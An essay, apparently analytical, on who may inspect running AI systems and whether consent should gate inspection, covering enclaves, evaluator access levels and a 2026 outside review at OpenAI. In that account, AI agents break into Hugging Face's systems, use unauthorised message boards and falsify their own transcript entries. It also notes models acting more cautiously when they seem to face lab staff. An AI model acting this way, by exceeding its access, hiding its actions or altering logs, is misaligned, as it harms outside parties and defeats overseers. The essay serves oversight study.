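# Consent and authority in the inspection of running AI systems

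## What it means to inspect a running AI system, and who might be asked

Inspecting a running AI system means examining a model that people are already using. An inspector may want to see the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the calculations it performs while writing an answer, the text that goes in and comes out, the logs of what it did, or the safeguards around it. The inspector might be a regulator, an outside evaluator, the developer's own safety team, or a business checking a system it has bought.

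These materials rarely sit in one place or belong to one party. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the EU AI Act and similar rules set their thresholds by the computing power used in training, and so treat the trained model as the thing to regulate. Once a model is in use, the company that trained it may not be the company that serves it, and the user is a third party. Each may have information to withhold from an inspector, often for good reasons, and each may be able to refuse.

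### A bank, its customers and its suppliers

Suppose a bank in the European Union offers its customers a chat assistant. A developer trained the model behind it. The bank, the deployer, wrote the instructions that the assistant follows and connected it to the bank's systems so that it can look up a balance or block a lost card. The bank's customers are the end users. A cloud company, the host, runs the model on its machines.

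The parties want different things kept secret. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the developer Anthropic, describes what each party usually wants. The model's owner wants to hide the weights and architecture from everyone else. Whoever supplies the data wants to hide the questions and answers. The host wants to assure both of them that it can see neither the model nor the data. But the computation needs all of it in readable form, since methods for computing on data that stays encrypted exist but are too slow for large models. At some point, therefore, the weights and the customer's question are both unencrypted on the same machine.

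Whose machine that is depends on how the bank bought the model. On Amazon Bedrock, a large cloud service for AI models, Amazon's cloud division copies each developer's software into accounts that only its own staff operate, according to AWS's *Data protection*. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it has no access to logs, prompts or answers. If the bank had bought the model directly from a developer, that developer would usually control the service and its logs. OpenAI, for instance, kept abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default when Ansari collected the large providers' documentation in May 2026.

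The table follows the Bedrock route and assumes ordinary hosting, without special hardware protection.

| What an inspector might examine | Who holds it | Who can technically open it | Whose secrets it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer; the host has a working copy | The developer and the host | The developer's |
| Internal computations | The host's machines, briefly, during each answer | The host, through the software that serves the model | The developer's (how the model works) and the customer's (what the conversation is about) |
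| Conversations | The bank, if it keeps records; the host during processing, and longer for some models | The bank and the host | The customers', and the bank's own instructions to the assistant |
| Tool-use logs | The bank, whose systems carry out the look-ups | The bank; the host sees whatever passes through the model | The customers' account details and the layout of the bank's systems |
| Safeguards | The developer (refusals trained into the model), the host (abuse detection) and the bank (its own filters and permissions) | Each party, for its own part | Each party's weak points |

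Evaluators describe their level of access to a model in terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts to the model and studies the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. White-box access also includes the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes for each piece of text. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, place grey-box access between the two, where the evaluator sees some internals, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers material such as training data, source code and logs, and notes that outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

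Deeper access exposes more of the developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that even an evaluator who sees only a model's next-word probabilities can work out parts of its architecture. They also warn that an evaluator with access to a safety classifier (a program that screens for harmful requests) learns how to get round it, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked.

But the scale tracks the developer's exposure and is a poor guide to anyone else's. It comes from testing for dangerous capabilities, much of which happens before release, when a model has no customers. Technically shallow access can be more intrusive than deeper access. In the bank's case, an evaluator who types invented questions into the assistant and one who reads last week's transcripts both see only inputs and outputs, but only the second learns about real people, including their debts and addresses.

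AI developers already read models' internal computations in live services. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as its input. In the simplest version, it multiplies the activations for each token (a word or part of a word) by a set of learned weights, averages the results over the whole prompt, and flags the prompt if the score passes a threshold. Since the model produces the activations anyway, the probe is the only extra computation. The team also tried passing uncertain cases to a full language model. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, while using it less than 10% of the time. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them,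 and attackers who adapt to the probe still often get through. Even so, Google has put such probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses.

The technique is also available to companies other than the largest. Khatri (2026) presents *Undercurrent*, an open-source tool that runs probes inside the software that serves a model and can stop an answer before the next token appears. A busy server handles many people's requests in one batch, and the tool traces each row of that shared calculation back to the request it came from. Whoever runs the server can therefore tie the internal computations in the bank's case to a particular conversation, and a probe counts as inspection even if no human reads the text.

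### Ability, authority and consent

People arguing about inspection often confuse ability, authority and consent. Ability is the technical means to open something, such as a key, a password or an administrator's account. Authority is the right to order an inspection, and comes from a contract or a law. Consent is the agreement of those whose secrets the inspection would expose. In the bank's case, each can exist without the others.

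Cloud engineers routinely have the ability to inspect a running system without the authority or consent to do so. Cohere, a developer that also sells hosting, explains in its *Security Model* that in conventional hosting, the company that supplies the machines can read anything in their memory. An engineer at the bank's host could copy a customer's question about a missed mortgage payment while the model is processing it. The engineer has no contractual right to do this and no customer's agreement, but only a rule and the engineer's willingness to follow it prevent it.

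In a regulated industry, a party can easily have the authority to inspect a system without the ability to do so. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, governs how banks and other financial firms manage their technology suppliers. According to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, European overseers can inspect suppliers that they have designated as critical, even outside the EU. Under the text in Advisera's *Article 30*, contracts for services that support a bank's critical or important functions must also give the bank, any third party it appoints, and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", and no other agreement may impede those rights. If the chat assistant supports such a function, the bank and its supervisor can both demand to inspect the host, but the host still cannot produce conversations that nobody stored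 or decrypt data to which it holds no key.

The right to inspect also does not settle what other people have agreed to. Article 30 lets the parties agree on a different form of assurance where an inspection would affect the supplier's other clients. The right may also conflict with national law. In November 2024 someone asked the European supervisors how a Finnish telecom operator could sign a clause granting this right, given that Finnish law restricts who may read the communications it carries. *DORA 134* records that EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, rejected the question without resolving the conflict, because its Q&A service does not take questions that put the legal framework itself in doubt.

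Consent alone does not give an inspector access. Suppose a customer tells a university researcher that she may study his chats with a bank's assistant. Unless he kept copies, she still needs the bank's records, which she cannot open and has no right to demand. The bank, in turn, may agree to a white-box examination of the model but have no weights to hand over.

On Amazon Bedrock, the demand for inspection can come from the developer, the ability to inspect from the host, and the consent from the deployer. As of October 2026, Anthropic required that someone be able to review what customers do with its models Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. AWS's *Data retention* says that the deployer, a business customer, has to switch on a setting that lets AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and lets AWS staff read them. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, staff read only traffic that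 an automatic classifier has flagged. Anthropic receives none of the content. A bank that insists on zero data retention, under which nobody keeps the text once a request is complete, gets an error message instead of an answer unless it has negotiated an exemption. Most models on the service carry no such condition.

The bank, as account holder, controls this setting, and its customers have no part in the choice. AWS also makes the account holder responsible for its end users' data. Whether a customer with mortgage trouble has agreed that AWS staff may read their data depends on what the bank told its customers and whether ticking a box at the bank counts as agreement. When a supplier says "the customer" consented, it may mean the account holder rather than the person whose data is read.

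### What enclaves and attestation change

In all of these cases, the end user's privacy depends on someone's promise not to look. Secure hardware can replace that promise. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Data in its memory stays encrypted until the processor needs it for a computation. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* says the protection holds even when an attacker has taken over the operating system. The engineer looking for the mortgage question would find only encrypted data.

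An enclave alone would still leave the bank relying on the host's word that it is using one. Mike Bursell, who heads the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body for this technology, explains in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* that the technology is meant for customers who do not trust the operator, so the operator's assurance is worth little. An attestation is a statement of exactly which software the enclave is running, signed by the hardware with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer can check it before sending any data. RAND uses the word more loosely, for documents that give assurance about a model's fairness or performance. A hardware attestation only identifies the software, so someone still has to judge whether that software is any good.

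With both in place, the host cannot look at a customer's data, where before it could only promise not to. Cohere sells a hosted service on this basis, and lists itself, its support staff and the cloud provider among those who cannot read a customer's prompts or answers. This changes what there is to consent to, because the host can't choose to make an exception or hand over the text under a court order.

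Inspection remains possible, but it has to happen inside the enclave, as part of the software that the customer checked. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* says that any component that can read weights, prompts, answers or intermediate calculations must sit within the attested boundary. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* mentions one possible inspector, a safety classifier whose signature the system would require before the model runs. The parties therefore have to settle the terms of inspection when they agree on the software. Adding an inspector later changes the software's fingerprint, and any customer who checks the fingerprint will notice.

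The inability is never total. Cohere concedes that an attacker might infer secrets from the hardware's timing, or tamper with it physically. An observer can still see when messages pass and how long they are, and the operator can switch the machine off. Customers also have to trust the chip makers, the service that checks attestations, and some firmware that outsiders cannot read. Claims of this kind can also have exceptions. AWS says Mantle, its newer engine for running models on Bedrock, removes any technical means for its operators to reach customer data. Yet in its abuse-detection rules, under the heading of "zero operator access", AWS reserves the right to keep and read flagged traffic for certain models.

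Leading models are not yet normally sold with enclave protection. In May 2026, Ansari found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock offered enclave-protected answers through its main programming interface, although the hardware was already on sale. A bank that buys one of these models in the usual way is therefore probably still relying on the seller's promises. Anthropic called its work on the technique early research and noted that not all AI chips fully supported it.

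### When the bank runs the model itself

The bank can also do without the cloud company. In December 2025 HSBC announced a multi-year partnership with the French developer Mistral AI, under which HSBC runs Mistral's commercial models on its internal systems. The bank is then both host and deployer, so an inspector who wants conversations or logs has one fewer company to ask.

The owner of a machine may be unable to inspect the model running on it. In the design that NVIDIA describes, a closed model arrives encrypted, and a separate service releases the key only to an enclave that has passed attestation. The machine's administrators can keep the service running but cannot read the weights or the text that passes through it. A supervisor who wanted to examine the weights would still need the developer's help, even if the computer were on the bank's own premises.

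Open-weight models are the extreme case, because the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and the bank runs its copy without any enclave or contract to restrain it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, acknowledges that the developer can no longer observe how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse, trace misuse to its source or take the release back. The developer can publish a repaired version, but it reaches only those who choose to install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can remove the safeguards relatively easily, and treats the misuse of such models as a problem that countries share.

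Anyone can give the published weights a full white-box examination without asking permission, which no closed model allows, but the bank may be running a different version. Many deployers fine-tune a downloaded model, or train it further on their own data, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless-looking data can weaken a model's safety training. To learn how the assistant behaves towards the bank's customers, an inspector needs the bank's filters, logs and copy of the model. The bank has access to all of these, and it can use a tool like *Undercurrent* to read the model's internal computations too. The developer can see none of this and may not even know that the bank has downloaded the model, so it may not know whom to ask.

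## Deciding whether an inspection should need consent

Oversight is consent-gated when a rule makes an inspection wait for someone's agreement. Such a rule gives that person or company a veto, so whoever designs it has to decide who should hold a veto and over which materials. The answer can differ within a single system. An inspector of the bank's chat assistant might need the developer's agreement to open the weights and each customer's agreement to read that customer's conversations, but no one's agreement to type invented questions into the chat window.

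### What consent can justify

Most of the theory comes from medicine and privacy law. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) borrows the philosopher Heidi Hurd's description of consent as "moral magic", because it can turn a trespass into a dinner party. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* gives the usual conditions for consent to have this effect. The person must understand what she is authorising, agree to it voluntarily, and be capable of making her own decisions.

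According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a competent adult's refusal normally rules out a substantial intrusion into her body or private sphere, even when experts think the intrusion would help her. The rule does not apply when other people face severe danger. The entry also gives reasons for such a rule: it protects people's welfare, guards against deceit and coercion, sustains trust, and keeps one person from having arbitrary control over another.

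These reasons apply unevenly to AI inspections. The bank's customer has a private sphere, but the developer and the bank are companies, whose claim to refuse rests on commercial secrets and on their duties to the people whose data they hold. A company's refusal on its own behalf should therefore count for less than a person's.

### The case for a veto

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American users of ChatGPT. 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, though nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT. Each participant also judged 30 short scenarios in which someone obtained their conversations. Participants found the sharing more acceptable when it came with informed consent, anonymity or the removal of personal details. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company made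 no detectable difference, nor did whether the purpose was research or advertising. An inspector therefore can't assume that users will accept an inspection because its purpose is good, but can address some of their objections without asking for consent by removing names and other personal details.

Developers object mainly on grounds of trade secrecy. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that outsiders with only ordinary access to a model's programming interface have extracted training data and trained copies of the model. Secrecy also hides defects, and only the developer knows whether a refusal protects a design or a defect. Limits on what inspectors may copy or publish would protect designs while still letting inspectors see defects.

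Doctors, lawyers and journalists have a different reason to refuse, because they hold other people's secrets. A patient who knows that inspectors may read her doctor's AI-written notes may tell the doctor less. Tran and colleagues report that concern for such data has already led organisations in medicine and journalism to adopt open models. A clinic that runs its own copy is harder for anyone to inspect. Still, professional confidentiality exists for the patient's benefit, and a clinic that misuses her records should not be able to use it to avoid inspection. An inspector can often test the clinic's software with invented patients.

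Inspectors can also abuse their position. Someone who reads a customer's messages about debt could leak them, or pass them to an investigator working on something else. A veto lets people keep out an inspector they have reason to fear. Close supervision of the inspector would prevent much of the same abuse, which reduces the need for a veto but doesn't remove it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common sense requires consent in medicine even where doctors could not get away with mistreating patients.

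Finally, an inspector who has the company's consent is likely to get better help. The bank's engineers know which log entries are tests and which filter was off last Tuesday, and a legal order can more easily make them hand over documents than speak candidly. In a similar argument about trust, medical ethicists say that patients who expect doctors to override them may stay away. But the people a system could harm also need to trust the inspection, and they have less reason to if the company could have blocked it.

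### The case against a veto

Refusing an inspection sometimes endangers people other than the person who refuses. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they harmed a company outside the arrangement between OpenAI and its evaluators. Medical ethics already makes an exception for severe danger to others. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* (2016) goes further and applies a duty of easy rescue, which holds that people ought to prevent serious harm to others when doing so requires little sacrifice. On this view, researchers may use health records without asking each patient.

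Both arguments are strongest when an inspector has a specific danger in view, and this limit matters for AI. An inspector who searches everyone's conversations in case one of them is dangerous intrudes on thousands of people to find a few. The intrusion may still be small if a program does the searching and discards what it does not flag, but it is hard to call it small if a person reads the text.

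A second objection is that much of the consent people give is too weak to deserve protection. Solove argues that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction. Companies write the terms, people accept them unread or lose the service, and even experts cannot foresee what an algorithm will do with the data. Solove would keep consent, because people should have some freedom to choose, but would let it authorise very little. Companies would also have duties to ask properly, respect users' reasonable expectations, be loyal to users, and avoid unreasonable risk.

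Other philosophers require less for valid consent. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that researchers must disclose information chiefly so that they do not gain illegitimate control over a person's decision. If so, consent can be valid even when the person does not understand everything she ought to have heard. A take-it-or-leave-it offer may also be acceptable, since on one view in the Stanford Encyclopedia, an offer undermines voluntary choice only if the offer itself unfairly removes options. A bank has probably not done that if customers can telephone instead of using the assistant, but it may have done so if it closed its telephone line before asking for consent.

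Even if Solove is right and a ticked box is only weak evidence that a customer agreed to an inspection, that is hardly a reason to inspect without her agreement. An explicit refusal also carries more weight than a careless acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that in medicine a refusal often stands even when the patient lacks the information needed for valid consent.

A user's consent also cannot cover everyone in the conversation. In *IDP-Bench*, Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026) study "interdependent privacy", in which one person's choices expose another's information. Their examples include an assistant that takes notes from recordings of meetings, where some participants may never have agreed to have the recording processed by an AI or the data shared later. The problem is common in ordinary use. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*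 (2026), ten people did tasks that involved material such as emails, and eight shared most of the sensitive details with a chatbot without any sign of trying to protect them.

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) examined conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose users had agreed to share what they typed. Over 70% of the queries contained personal information, even though WildChat's makers had already removed some of it. This figure overstates the number of real people exposed, because the detection software also counted names that may have been fictional. But some users had pasted in private emails and text messages verbatim.

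If one user cannot consent for everyone, her agreement is not enough to make an inspection fair to the other people whose information it covers, and overriding her refusal exposes them too. It is better to remove or avoid their information, but automatic tools may miss some of these people. Hussain and colleagues tested eight open models on invented scenarios, and seven models scored below 74% at identifying the other people whose information was at stake. Newer models may do better.

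### When the guilty refuse

The most practical objection to a veto is that those with something to hide will use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a version of this problem among developers. Without credible audits, a careless company can make much the same safety claims as a careful one and spend less. The paper also predicts that companies that pass rigorous audits will gain a competitive advantage, which would put those that refuse at a disadvantage even where refusal is legal. How much this self-selection matters depends on who refuses, as an example with invented numbers shows.

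Suppose 1,000 businesses deploy a model and 10 of them misuse it. An inspector asks every business for permission to inspect. Of the 990 honest businesses, 891 (90%) agree, but only one of the 10 misusers does. The inspector examines all 892 businesses that agreed, makes no mistakes, and finds one misuser. The other nine are among the 108 businesses that refused.

| Invented consent rates | Businesses inspected | Misusers found, out of 10 | Businesses refusing | Misusers among the refusers |
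|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of honest, 10% of misusers | 892 | 1 | 108 | 9 (8.3%) |
| 90% of both groups | 900 | 9 | 100 | 1 (1.0%) |
| 50% of honest, 10% of misusers | 496 | 1 | 504 | 9 (1.8%) |

In the first row, misusers are nine times as likely as honest businesses to refuse (90% against 10%), so a refusal multiplies the odds of misuse by nine. With 10 misusers and 990 honest businesses, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 1 to 11. Refusal is therefore evidence of misuse, but 99 of the 108 refusers are honest, so it could justify further questions but not a penalty.

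In the second row, both groups consent at the same rate. The inspector does almost the same amount of work but finds nine misusers instead of one, and a refusal carries no information. The third row shows that refusal is weak evidence of misuse when honest businesses often refuse, perhaps because their lawyers tell them to.

Selection also distorts estimates. In the first case, the inspector finds misuse at about 0.1% of the businesses examined, although the true rate is 1%. An official who relied on that figure would think the problem was roughly a ninth of its actual size. Inspecting the 108 refusers would uncover the other nine misusers with an eighth of the work, but it would also subject 99 honest businesses to an inspection they had declined.

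The assumed 10% consent rate among misusers makes sense only if they know they are misusing the system. A bank whose assistant leaks account details by accident does not know about the leak, and would probably agree to an inspection as readily as any other bank. Inspection by consent should therefore be much better at finding accidents than deliberate misuse. Asking for consent also warns deliberate misusers, who could agree to an inspection and remove the evidence before it starts. *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?* (2022), a review of medical research, found some authors making a related argument, that asking is impractical when people would behave differently if they knew a study's purpose.

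### What medical records show about refusers

Medical researchers often need patients' permission to read their records, so they have tested whether patients who consent differ from those who do not. In *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records*, Kho, Duffett and colleagues (2009) reviewed 17 studies covering 161,604 eligible patients. About 67% consented, with rates ranging from 37% to 93% across studies. Consenters and non-consenters differed in age, sex, race, income, education or health, but the differences had no consistent direction or size. For example, consenters had more disability or other illness than non-consenters in two studies, but less disability in two others.

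Later studies have found large biases, still in different directions. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, studied 2,202 men who were due to have a first prostate biopsy. A waiver let the researchers read all the men's records, and they knew which men had given written consent to a separate study that required a blood sample. Cancer was found in 58% of those who consented and 69% of those who did not. After adjustment for age, test results and other factors, the consenters' odds of cancer were 59% lower. Some men may have refused to give blood or fill in questionnaires but would have let a researcher read their records.

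By contrast, *REPRESENT*, a study of more than 40,000 Swiss hospital patients, found that the 36% who gave general consent to research had more illnesses than the rest and were more likely to have cancer, though less likely to have dementia or a drug problem.

Requiring consent can also exclude a whole group from the data. Macleod and Watt (2008), in *The impact of consent on observational research*, reanalysed a study of women with breast cancer, keeping only those who had later given consent. This removed every woman whose cancer was locally advanced or had spread when she first saw a doctor. If inspecting AI systems required consent, inspectors could likewise have many cases to examine but none of the ones that matter most.

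The way researchers ask also has a large effect. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) describes an Australian trial in which researchers wanted to link children's vaccination and hospital records. They asked one group of mothers to reply if they agreed, and 21% did, while in another group, asked to reply if they objected, only 4% did. Most mothers in the first group had not answered. An inspector would make a serious mistake by treating an unanswered letter as a refusal, and refusal as a sign of guilt.

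Medical studies therefore support the invented example's claim that those who agree may not represent the rest, but not the direction or ninefold size of its gap. Patients seldom refuse in order to hide the disease a researcher is studying, whereas deliberate misusers have a motive to hide their misuse. It seems reasonable to expect a stronger bias among deliberate misusers, but the 10% figure remains a guess.

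An inspector can measure the bias. Kho and colleagues recommend that researchers who must ask for consent also collect a few basic facts about everyone eligible, to compare those who agree with those who do not. A regulator could do the same with deployers, for example by requiring each one to report its line of business and how often automatic filters flagged its traffic. For low-risk studies, Kho and colleagues prefer to waive consent and instead protect patients by collecting as little personal information as possible and restricting who can see it.

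### Four questions for each layer

A decision-maker can ask the same four questions about the developer's model, the deployer's systems and the end user's conversations, and may reach a different answer for each.

A party's refusal should carry less weight when skipping the inspection could harm others. A dangerous capability in the model could hurt people who have no dealings with the developer, which weakens the developer's claim to a veto. Faults in the bank's setup mostly endanger its customers, so the bank should not make the final decision either. A customer who asks the assistant about her own debts may be risking only her own interests, so her refusal deserves the most respect.

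Consent should come from the person whose secrets the inspection would expose, who may not be the account holder. A bank can consent to the inspection of its own instructions to the assistant, but it has a weaker claim to consent for its customers' messages. When a business demands that its supplier retain nothing, it helps to ask whether the business is protecting itself or its clients. If a conversation contains several people's secrets, the inspector should remove them or find another way to get the information they need.

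Goyal and colleagues tested whether a narrower inspection would be enough by training small programs to carry out three kinds of audit, varying how much of the model each program could see and how many queries it had. More queries helped far more than access to internals when the task was to measure whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently. Detecting a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input required access to the model's internals. With only the model's yes-or-no outputs, the auditing program did no better than chance, however much data it had.

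The third task was to detect lies told by large language models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a program given 3,000 transcripts but none of the model's internal layers scored 0.90. A program given 100 transcripts and one internal layer scored 0.92, and further layers added almost nothing. If that held for real conversations, a developer that gave up the secrecy of one layer could spare thousands of users from having their messages read. The result may not generalize, since even with full access the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in the programs' training data.

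**Can anyone check the inspector?** The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that robust consent is needed more when a practitioner has conflicting interests and little supervision. An inspector needs consent less when someone independent reads a log of every file access than when the inspector works unobserved. For studies of anonymised health records, the entry suggests that consent may protect patients poorly, because the main risk is a data breach and few patients can judge how likely that is. Technical and legal safeguards may protect them better, with a democratic decision about the remaining risk. The debate over government access to encrypted conversations raises the same question of oversight, since the people under surveillance usually cannot check who is reading.

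The answers can conflict, and then the order of work matters. If someone suspects that the bank's assistant reveals one customer's balance to another, an inspector can start by testing it with invented accounts, which expose no customer's private information. If those tests are inconclusive, the bank's supervisor has good reason to insist on the tool-use logs even if the bank objects, because the customers would bear the harm. The inspector should examine real conversations last, with names removed and an independent record of what the inspector opened. If a person still has to read a conversation with the customer's identity visible, the inspector should ask the customer first, unless waiting for an answer would put other people in serious danger.

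## Agreeing access with an outside evaluator

A developer that consents to an inspection must still set its terms, such as which systems the evaluator may open, how many days the work may take, and who can cut a paragraph from the report. Through these terms, the developer can rule out most of the inspection it agreed to.

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a developer's models before release, through a programming interface. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for embedded assessments, in which evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. The evaluators can see how the developer uses and supervises its own most capable models, and the developer doesn't have to send sensitive material over the internet. The two sides have seven questions to settle: what the evaluators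 may examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms bind both sides, what they publish, and where they take serious concerns.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One member of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic, testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). The tester found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. For the second assessment, which followed the break-in at Hugging Face, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of that visit in enough detail to show how each one affected the findings.

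### What the evaluator may examine

OpenAI and the evaluators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI requested the last question.

OpenAI also set the dates, from June 26 to July 13, 2026. It told METR that a model had first gained administrator access to a shared software repository on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The evaluators could not check the first claim because doing so was out of scope. OpenAI reported that its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and went on compromising its systems after July 13. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality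 of its internal investigation, its planned repairs, and how training had produced such behaviour.

Three people with a few days need a narrow scope, but their report, however careful, does not show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. The evaluators also had no right to follow the evidence past July 13. Charnock and colleagues propose that the parties agree in advance how to request more access when something unexpected turns up, which could include a way to change the dates.

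They also propose that any embedded assessment cover at least three things: whether the developer's monitoring covers its internal agents and someone acts on the alarms, what the agents can reach if monitoring fails, and whether the models act as their developers intend throughout training and use.

To answer the last question, evaluators may want to read samples of public traffic. If the bank's assistant runs on the developer's service, a sample could include conversations with the bank's customers. The developer cannot consent for them, so the contract should say whether the evaluator will see real conversations and, if so, who will remove the names first. This problem largely did not arise in the OpenAI review because its transcripts came from a cybersecurity test.

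### How deep the access goes

*Expanding External Access*, by Charnock and colleagues (January 2026), proposed three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to use both.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including written reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards | The standing instructions, dual-use topics in the training data, how well the safeguards perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
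| AL2 | Adds grey-box access: fine-tuning, next-word probabilities, responses of the safety classifiers | Adds the methods behind the developer's internal tests and the settings of the model's tools | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Adds white-box access: activations and the classifiers themselves | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A model whose release depends on the results |

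The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. The paper matches its access levels to three standards in the code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. It describes AL2 as within the companies' reach, and reports that no outside evaluator was yet known to have tried white-box methods on a closed model. The time given to evaluators also fell well short in practice. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025, had about a week.

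The levels don't fit an investigation like the one at OpenAI well. The evaluators read about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, which only AL3 includes. Yet they couldn't prompt the main model involved, which even AL1 allows, and they had six days. A contract for "AL2 access" would have settled little about what they could examine. A contract that lists the systems, records and people the evaluator will be able to reach is safer.

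Access to a company's staff may matter most to an outside evaluator. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents is the same as giving none, because the auditor can't get anything done. At OpenAI, the evaluators received 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which reduced to more than 70,000 messages and files. They had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems and had to ask for each dataset, so they depended on staff to explain how the company had put the data together. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

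Even so, three people could not read it all. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and paid for this with about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. METR estimates that the same model powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The evaluators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out, and they found that the analysis tended to reflect the point of view of the agents it described. An evaluator could repeat part of the reading on the developer's premises with an open-weight model that the developer did not make, though that model might be less capable.

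Employee-like access can also distort what an evaluator sees. The research organisation Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who they appeared to be talking to. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who works from a company account should still repeat some tests under an ordinary customer's identity.

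### How long the evaluator stays, and when

The OpenAI visit was supposed to last two days. The evaluators arrived on the evening of July 29 with about 80 transcripts to read, asked for more, and received the full message board late on the final day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back for August 5 and 6. The evaluators then worked out that their transcripts, by then about 285, covered only a minority of the activity in the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30%.

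On a third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the evaluators already had. OpenAI had selected them with a simple search whose logic the evaluators could follow. METR learned only then that agents had falsified entries in some of their own transcripts, about 7% of the total. The falsified entries METR found were small tests. But an evaluator who relies on a company's logs needs to know that the system under inspection can alter them, and a review that ended on schedule would have missed this.

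A fixed period is easy to plan and may persuade a nervous developer to take part. A flexible period lasts until the evaluators finish an agreed set of tests, usually up to a maximum length. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, because developers change their internal systems so often that findings go out of date. They point to American nuclear power plants, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors. If there are too few evaluators for that, they would accept regular flexible reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents.

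If reviews happen only when the developer invites them, the developer can choose a time that suits it, a selection problem that affects all inspection by consent. A fixed timetable removes that choice but gives staff time to prepare. The parties can instead agree on events that trigger a review, such as a new model or a failed safeguard, although outsiders often learn of such events only if the developer reports them. Unannounced visits are harder to prepare for but also hard to arrange, since an evaluator needs vetting, a company laptop and often an escort. An evaluator who already has a badge and a desk could make spot checks much more easily, which is another advantage of a continuous presence.

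### Refusing a request

An evaluator will ask for things nobody foresaw. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer grant each relevant request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell the evaluator. Their standard is parity, meaning evaluators should see what the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see.

OpenAI gave a reason of this kind when the evaluators could not query the main model. It said that after the incident it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to research, so its own researchers could not use it either. By that account, the evaluators had parity with OpenAI's researchers. The reason is also sensible, since the model had just taken part in a large attack. But under parity, a developer can keep a model from outsiders by keeping it from its staff as well. A contract could require the developer to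 preserve any model involved in an incident and to let evaluators test it under supervision.

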